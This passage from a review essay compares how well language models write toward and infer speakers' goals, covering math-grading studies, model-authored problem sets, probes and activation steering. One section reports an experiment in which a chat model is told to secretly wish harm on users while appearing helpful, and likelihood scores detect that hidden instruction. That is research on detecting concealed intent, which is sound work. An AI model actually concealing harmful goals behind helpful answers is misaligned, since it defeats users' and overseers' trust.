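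The writers were also answering a question they had no reason to conceal, whereas the speaker in Ruth's conversation denies having a purpose. The result is good evidence that models can infer what a cooperative writer set out to do, at least as well as these students could. It doesn't bear directly on the asymmetry, because nobody compared the models' writing with the students'.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

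Researchers have found a large gap between writing and reading in mathematics, which has a clearer standard of correctness than conversation. Sun and colleagues built 1,001 flawed solutions to mathematics problems that keep the original final answer. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, replaced the argument with circular reasoning, or deleted a fact from the problem so that the solution appears to invent it. Models and people graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a flaw as caught if the grade was below 3.

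The nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. Flawed reasoning with a right answer was much harder for them:

| Grader | Solves the problem | Catches flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least 94.7% | 78.9% |
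| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% |

The 195 human participants scored 6 points lower at grading than at solving. Claude Fable 5, the best grader, scored at least 11 points lower, and GPT-5 scored at least 43 points lower.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. People worked on a subset of grade-school problems, while the models' set included harder competition problems, on which the models graded worse. People were also generally stricter, marking down 17% of the flawless solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. One can correct for strictness by subtracting the percentage of flawless solutions a grader marks down from the percentage of flawed ones it marks down. The difference is about 58 points for people, between 42 and 48 for GPT-5, and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. By this measure the newest models grade better than these participants,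 although their grading still falls further below their solving ability than people's does.

One of the flawed solutions is for a problem about Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike ride, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops. DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but inferred that the student had subtracted them mentally and gave full marks.

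Supplying a missing step is good listening in conversation, as when Barb says that she has to work and Alan infers the rest, but a grader who does the same will overlook gaps. People were also close to chance at noticing missing steps, so some of these "errors" may reflect a reasonable view that an obvious step can go unsaid. That defence is weaker for the models than it sounds, because their instructions explained how to grade incomplete and disordered reasoning.

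Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *answer confirmation bias*. The model often solves the problem itself, sees that its answer matches the solution's, and then overlooks or excuses the solution's flaws. For each of four open models, the researchers took solutions that the model had wrongly approved and changed the final answer to a wrong one. Between 50% and 87% of the approvals became rejections. This shows that the answer strongly influences the grade, but a wrong answer is itself a good reason to mark a solution down. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of bias, because the models rationalised or ignored flaws when the answer was right and seldom did so when it was wrong.

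The researchers also tested whether the models' activations contained information about the flaws that the models didn't use in grading. When one model had graded solutions correctly, a probe of its activations distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones with 89% accuracy. On flawed solutions that the model had approved, the probe did worse than chance. It may partly have learned to predict the model's grade, since the grades were correct in all its training examples. But a second probe, whose training also included misjudged solutions, did little better on them. The probes therefore gave no sign that the model had unused information about these errors.

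### Setting problems and solving them

In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had models set problems for one another. Each of 19 entries wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other entries' problems. Some entries were the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. A separate model checked any problem that at least one solver got wrong, and 559 of the 570 problems remained after this check.

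The researchers gave each solver an ability *s* and each problem a difficulty *d*, and fitted them so that

P(solver answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

An author's rating is the average difficulty of its problems, with less credit for problems it answered wrongly itself. GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best author. Grok 4.20 was a strong solver, rated 1950, but had the lowest author rating, 1020. One of its problems required little more than putting numbers into a standard formula, and every other entry solved it.

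Xu and colleagues describe the two abilities as partially decoupled. Across the 19 entries, the solving and authoring ratings correlate at about 0.6, so good solvers tend to be good authors, with large exceptions. The authoring ratings are noisy because they rest on only 30 problems per author, 39% of which stumped no solver, so the true correlation may be higher.

Four models took part at both high and low reasoning effort. At low effort, they scored 310 to 680 points lower as solvers and 127 to 416 points lower as authors. Solving seems to depend more on deliberation than authoring does, though averaging in so many easy problems may also shrink the differences between authors.

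Models sometimes failed to solve their own problems. Kimi K2.5 wrote a sound problem about how many sets of numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which most of the other models found.

A dialogue author can't make quite this mistake, because somebody else supplies the goal. *MathDuels* also rewards authors when their readers fail, whereas a good author of Ruth's conversation makes it possible to infer her goal. The *MathDuels* results are therefore weak evidence of how large the gap should be in dialogue. They do show that ranking models by one of these skills can be a misleading guide to how they rank in the other.

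### What decides which side looks stronger

Reading accuracy depends heavily on how much of the answer the reader is given. GPT-5 named the right event in 45% of the allegories when asked for an ordinary reader's thoughts, and in 93% when asked about a historical allusion. When given two events to choose from, it picked the right one 99% of the time, even though the other was an event that models had mistakenly suggested. Sieker and Zarrieß's listeners were near the easy end of this range, whereas someone reading a real conversation is usually near the hard end, with no list of goals and no warning that there is one to find.

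How well models write also depends on how much freedom the task gives them. An author who may write any plausible conversation about a car has more ways to succeed than one who must fill a gap with the right word or write a clue that some but not all of the players will understand. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* makes the general point that generating under constraints is harder than sampling freely. In *MathDuels*, solvers failed 5% of the time on problems that four strong authors wrote in one step, and 25% of the time when the same authors had to plan their problems and then make them harder. Constraints don't always make writing harder than reading, though. In the word task, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every gap correctly and made mistakes only as listeners.

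The reader can also be misled by a cue that the writer never faces. In mathematics this was a correct final answer, which made bad reasoning look sound. In Ruth's conversation it is "No reason", which fits small talk, so a reader who already favours that interpretation may stop looking for another. If dialogue works like grading, models should miss a speaker's goal most often when a remark seems to confirm the obvious interpretation. Prompting models to look for a hidden motive should then help, as it did with the allegories, but it may also lead them to find hidden motives in genuine small talk.

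## Evidence from likelihoods and internal activations

When a model reads Ruth's conversation and answers "small talk", it may lack information about her goal, or it may have that information but not use it. A better way of questioning the same model might bring out unused information, but if the information is missing, the task requires a model that reads dialogue better.

A wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Two 2026 studies looked for information about something close to a speaker's intent that a model has but doesn't use. One examined a model's likelihoods, and the other examined a model's *activations*, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes the text.

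### Scoring answers under two descriptions of the writer

Amram tested whether likelihoods can reveal a hidden instruction behind ordinary-looking answers. The main experiment used Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, in two versions. The *base model* has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant, and the chat model has had both. The procedure has four steps:

1. The chat model answers 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. It does so under various hidden instructions and also with none. One instruction gives it a secret desire to harm the user, but adds that there is no opportunity here and that it should act helpful, harmless and honest.
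2. Filters remove answers that might give the instruction away. A word filter drops answers containing words like "revenge", and the chat model, acting as a judge, drops any that seem harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's reply.
3. The base model scores each remaining answer twice, as the continuation of two transcripts. One transcript opens by describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and the other describes an assistant that simply replies to messages.
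4. Amram subtracts one log-likelihood from the other and adds up the differences over several answers from the same source.

For an answer *x* to a question *q*, with descriptions *A* and *B* of the writer, the score is

Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

A positive score favours *A*. If the priors are equal, this is the channel method described earlier, but with a description of the writer instead of a goal.

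Amram reports scores for a few answers from a comparison between the secret wish to harm and a secret wish to become the user's closest friend. Two answers written under the harm instruction scored +0.7 and +1.1, for a total of +1.8. Two written under the friendship instruction scored −1.4 and −0.5, for a total of −1.9. Taken at face value, +1.8 means odds of e^1.8, or about 6 to 1, in favour of harm. But one of the answers written under the harm instruction only suggests talking privately to a group member who did too little work, and Amram found it very hard to see a secret intention in any of the answers.

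Most single answers are weak evidence, so the results depend on how many answers the method combines. Amram measures success by *AUC*, the probability that a set of answers from source *A* scores higher than a set from source *B*. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In distinguishing the wish to harm from no instruction, the method had an AUC of 0.62 with one answer, 0.80 with ten and 0.94 with 30. This is roughly the improvement expected from combining independent scores that follow a bell curve, which would raise an AUC of 0.62 for one answer to about 0.95 for 30.

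Amram then showed the chat model that had written the answers both candidate instructions and one answer, and asked it which assistant had written that answer. Over the same 30 answers, the chat model's AUC was 0.36 and GPT-4.1's was 0.48.

The chat model's likelihoods identified the instruction behind its answers far better than its replies did. Scoring a single answer under the two real instructions gave an AUC of 0.97, but when the model was given the same two instructions and asked which one was behind the answers, it didn't beat chance even with 30 answers. The high AUC is in some ways unsurprising, because the likelihoods of the model that wrote a text are the best possible test of which instruction it was written under. These results show that a model that writes well for an instruction can fail to identify it when asked, even though its likelihoods contain nearly all the information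 needed.

### Where asking did as well, and where nothing worked

The other comparisons involved instructions to love owls, eagles or trains. In some, the chat model wrote number sequences instead of answering dilemmas. The table gives AUC for sets of 30.

| Sources compared | Material | Base model's likelihoods | Olmo chat model, asked | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no instruction | Answers | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
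| Secret harm or secret friendship | Answers | 0.88 | at most 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Owls or no instruction | Answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0.5 |
| Owls or no instruction | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Owls or trains | Answers | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Owls or trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles | Answers | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
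| Owls or eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Asking the model directly worked as well as likelihoods for telling owl lovers from uninstructed writers by their answers. The difference was obvious even after filtering, since the owl lovers wrote "I" in 56% of answers and the others in 4%. Asking also worked nearly as well for telling owls from eagles in number sequences. An earlier version of the paper used that case as its main example of a gap between the two methods, but the gap mostly disappeared once Amram presented the two candidates in both orders in the direct questions. Some other reported gaps between a model's probabilities and its answers may also come from poorly designed questions.

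The AUC of 0.02, far below chance, means that the chat model's answers separated the two kinds of number sequence almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. The model used the relevant information but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Arai and Ren describe a milder version of this error in DRInQ, where models often pick up the right cue but misjudge how strong an inference it supports.

Amram also tested six possible sources at once. With 30 answers, the base model's likelihoods identified the right source 56% of the time, against 17% by chance. The two models asked directly stayed at chance and favoured "no instruction" for most answers, GPT-4.1 in 91% of cases. This preference may reflect a strong prior that assistants have nothing to hide, but it doesn't account for the failure. When Amram corrected for each model's general preference among the six options, the two models still reached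 only 17% and 23%, while the likelihood method reached 62%.

### What the likelihood score responds to

The main result of 0.94 is weaker evidence about harmful intent than it appears, because a description saying only that the assistant has some hidden intention, which it has no chance to act on, did just as well, at 0.95. That description also perfectly separated owl lovers from uninstructed writers, although the owl lovers were told to show their love rather than hide it. Amram concludes that such a description mostly detects whether the model was given any instruction.

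The comparison between harm and friendship is better evidence because the two instructions differ only in the secret desire. The matching descriptions, which closely followed the original instructions, gave an AUC of 0.88, and no unrelated pair of descriptions ranked the sources in the right direction. But when Amram described the assistants more loosely, as having a "hidden harmful" or a "hidden benevolent" intention, AUC fell to 0.56, which means the base model could barely tell the two intentions apart.

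Paraphrasing the descriptions of owl and train lovers had little effect, with AUC between 0.87 and 1.00. Giving the chat model a milder instruction, such as being fascinated by owls, weakened the signal itself, and AUC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.77. When another variant of the instruction forbade any mention of the favourite bird, the base model could hardly distinguish owl lovers from eagle lovers by their answers (0.56), so some of the earlier signal probably came from words or style associated with each bird.

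The scores also overstate the evidence, usually by a factor of about three. After correction, the sum of +1.8 above gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. For harm against no instruction, the sum over 30 answers has to exceed about 11 before harm becomes the more likely source. This problem doesn't affect AUC, which depends only on which source scores higher, but it matters when using likelihoods in Bayes' rule to calculate a probability. Amram could correct the scores by having the same chat model write new answers under each instruction. Corrections taken from a different model or a different pair of instructions didn't work. Ruth's scores can't be corrected the same way, because nobody can have her repeat her conversation with another goal in mind.

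Amram repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and got similar or better results on the dilemmas, including an AUC of 1.00 for harm against no instruction. Likelihoods from Qwen's base model also reached 0.82 on Olmo's answers, so a model from another family can detect at least some of the signal. Qwen's chat model reached only 0.61 on those answers, even when it scored them under the real instructions. These results leave open why GPT-4.1 failed. Amram did not measure its likelihoods, which may have contained little information about another company's model. No independent replication of the study is known.

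Ruth's conversation differs from this material in ways that limit the comparison. Her turns serve her goal, whereas the model with a secret wish to harm was told not to act on it. Even on prompts designed to give it the chance, its replies were harmful no more often than those of an uninstructed model. Amram tested no human readers, but most people would presumably do little better than chance on the filtered answers. A model that misses the hidden instruction would therefore not be a worse reader than people, as the authoring-solving asymmetry requires it to be. Ruth also speaks only a few times, while the likelihood method needed many answers, each to a different question.

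### Likelihoods in conversations with several turns

A few studies have used similar methods on conversation. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) built a shopping assistant and a household robot that keep a list of goals the user might have. After each user reply, the method prompts Llama 3 8B to role-play a person with each goal and calculates how likely that person would be to say those words. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. If the user asks for something sweet, for example, "I want cocoa" becomes more probable relative to "I want noodles".

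The method can also detect when the right goal isn't on the list. One candidate is an "unspecified goal", for which Llama role-plays a person without being told what that person wants. If the user's words fit this candidate best, none of the listed goals explains them well, so the system prompts a model for new ones. For example, if the only goals listed for Ruth were a trip and small talk, her question about the car might fit the unspecified goal best, and the system would then search for a goal such as borrowing.

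Human raters preferred the shopping baskets and robot actions of the full system, which uses likelihoods to infer the goal, to those of a system that asked a model to pick the likeliest goal. But they did not significantly prefer the full system to one that planned from the conversation without tracking goals. The comparison is small, with 13 human evaluations for shopping and 19 for the robot. A language model played the users, who had no reason to conceal what they wanted, and the raters judged the baskets and actions rather than the inferred goals.

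In a separate test of the likelihood calculation, Llama 3 8B chose correctly among 20 candidates 94% of the time, and the larger 70B version 88%. These scores are less impressive than they look because the models only had to match a sentence with a paraphrase of it. The text they scored was the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and four of the candidate "goals" were rewordings of that answer.

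The successor, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), dropped text likelihoods. Its system asks a model which of two goals is likelier, repeats this for many pairs, and ranks the goals by their wins. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this found the right answer every time when rewordings of it were among the candidates, whereas asking for the best candidate or for a set of probabilities was right 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates, every method scored between 27% and 37%, because weighing candidates well helps little if the right one is missing. A solver with no list of Ruth's possible goals must also generate candidates and may leave out the right one, though these questions aren't conversations.

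*AutoToM* (2025) also combines Bayes' rule with direct questions, but it asks a model whether a statement is likely, given a character's beliefs and goal, and uses the answer as the likelihood. One of its prompts states that a character who wants to hinder others will probably say things that differ from their beliefs. This instruction could stop a solver from taking Ruth's "No reason" at face value, but it also supplies part of the reasoning that a test of solving is meant to measure.

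There is also some evidence that predicting a conversation narrows down the speaker's goal without any such procedure, as Andreas's account implies. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) had language models write possible next turns for a dialogue, sometimes without giving them the speaker's goal. A small share of the turns written without the goal matched it anyway, and that share grew as the models saw more of the preceding conversation. Some of this may be due to the topic, since most things people say about a car suit a few likely goals.

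### Reading a sender's intent from activations

In *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026), Alex Kwon looked for intent in a model's activations. In each message, the sender shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants it either recognised as an achievement or evaluated critically. The opening clause expresses the wish, for example by saying that the sender is proud of the object or would rather hear the flaws now. Both versions end with the same words. Kwon wrote eight phrasings for each wish and used them with 60 objects.

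Kwon recorded the model's activations just before it replied and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell the two wishes apart. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising words. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48 under the same conditions, about chance. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.74 in an early layer to 1.00 at layer 24 of 36. It also reached 1.00 in five other models and about 0.99 in two base models, so the distinction doesn't depend on chat training.

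The clause asking for criticism contains a request, unlike the one expressing pride, so the probe might have detected only whether there was a request. Kwon checked this with a version in which both senders make a request, one for celebration and one for criticism. Accuracy was still at least 0.95 at the best layer of each of the four models tested, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

Ruth never says what she wants, so Kwon's experiment on unstated wishes is more relevant. In it, the sender mentions that the object is a birthday present for a parent, which implies a wish for appreciation, or that it is going into a portfolio, which implies a wish for scrutiny. The probe identified the implied wish with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy across the six models. Word counts predicted it with 0.65 accuracy, so the two kinds of message differed partly in vocabulary. Birthday presents are also a warmer subject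 than portfolios. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy was 0.83 in one model and 0.63 in another. The probe may have relied partly on warmth in the second model, since its accuracy there wasn't far above chance.

These results are good evidence that small models infer more from a message than it literally says, at least when the possible wishes are few and easy to tell apart. They don't show that a model could name the wish, because Kwon measured how the models acted on it instead of asking them to name it.

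### Changing the reply by changing the activations

Qwen2.5 3B honoured a wish for recognition in 65% of its replies and offered feedback that nobody had asked for in the other 35%. Kwon then *steered* the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it wrote, in the direction that the probe had learned to associate with a wish for recognition. At layer 30, a half-strength shift raised the rate to 82% and a full-strength one to 98%. Three people, including Kwon, checked a sample of replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By their majority vote, the rate in this sample rose from 71% to 100%.

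The table shows how often each model honoured the wish for recognition, in percent.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93 | 96 |

Only the first three models clearly failed to act on a wish that the probe could decode perfectly. The others already acted on it most of the time, and their improvements were within the margin of error. Size doesn't fully explain this difference, since Mistral is about as large as the models that failed and Phi is smaller than most of them.

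Kwon interprets the improvement as the model using an intent that it had represented but discarded. The improvement does seem to depend on the direction of the shift. In the two models where Kwon tried 48 random shifts of the same strength, none had as large an effect. The direction also differs from the one that best predicts whether a reply will contain feedback.

But Kwon's results for people who had asked for criticism weaken this interpretation. The same shift reduced how often the two smaller Qwen models offered these senders feedback, from 77% and 80% of the time to 7% and 12%. Before steering, the models gave feedback about 40 percentage points more often to people who wanted criticism than to people who wanted recognition. After steering, the difference was 10 points or less. The models had been making some use of the information about what each sender wanted, and steering made them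 nearly ignore it. If steering had made them use it more, the difference would have grown. Llama's difference stayed at roughly 25 points.

The experiment therefore shows that this direction influences whether a model gives feedback. It is weaker evidence that the models failed because they didn't use information they had. A simpler explanation is that the three models tend strongly to offer feedback, and the sender's wish only partly counteracts this tendency. Kwon acknowledges that differences in this tendency may explain why only some models failed.

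Telling Qwen2.5 3B in its prompt what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering. It raised the rate from 65% to 93%, which the study could not distinguish from the 98% reached with steering. A vaguer prompt, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered the rate to 45%. This prompt seems to have pushed the model toward helping. Prompting a model to think about a speaker's goal without stating the goal may therefore make its replies worse.

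Steering failed altogether for another pair of wishes, to have a difficulty heard or to have it solved. The probe identified the implied wish with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts, but the learned shift changed the models' behaviour no more than random shifts did. Kwon reports this null result and a pre-registered test that failed to explain why only some models act on a wish for recognition.

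### Information a model contains and information it uses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. The probe may have detected something that only tends to occur with the property of interest, as warmth may with a wish for recognition. Later layers may not use the information. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, which is why Kwon compared the probe with others trained on shuffled labels.

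*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how large the difference can be. The researchers broke down the direction of a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B into simpler features. Only about 12% of the features that contributed most to the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answers. Removing the features that were important for both changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that were important only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. If probes for intent are similar, much of what a probe detects in Ruth's conversation may have little to do with how the model would answer a question about her.

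To find unused information, researchers would ideally compare a probe and an answer on the same item. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does this for questions about what causes what, using

Δ = probe accuracy − answer accuracy

A large positive Δ suggests that the activations contain an answer that the model fails to give. The study also requires the probe's output to reverse when the facts in the text are reversed, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed on wording alone. Kwon's study provides the first term of Δ for intent, but not the second.

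A probe's results can be compared directly with a model's written answers only if both are measured on the same scale, and they aren't always. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that a probe of Qwen2.5 7B separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap, but AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, and 45.1% is a detection rate that would rise if the model flagged more cases as dangerous. The gap is probably still large, since a probe that good could catch most of the dangerous cases with few false alarms. However, methods that intervene on the model's internals could not correct its errors, so finding information in a model's activations doesn't guarantee a way to make the model use it.

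Sometimes probes find no sign of unused information. When Sun and colleagues probed a model that had approved flawed solutions to mathematics problems, the probes did no better than the model's own grades. It is unknown whether wrong answers about goals are more like the medical cases or the mathematical ones, because no known study has probed a model for a speaker's goal in whole dialogues that the model then misread.

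Model size may also limit how far these findings apply. In the grammar tests by Song and colleagues, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of sentences, and larger models did better when asked directly. Pasternak found a similar pattern for emphasis, although even large models did worse when asked for a yes or no about one sentence at a time than when asked to choose between two. Amram and Kwon measured likelihoods or activations only in models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 14 billion or fewer. At these sizes, one would expect a model's answers to be less accurate than its probabilities, whatever the subject. Larger models' answers may reflect more of the same information, but outsiders can rarely check because the companies that run the strongest models don't give access to their activations.
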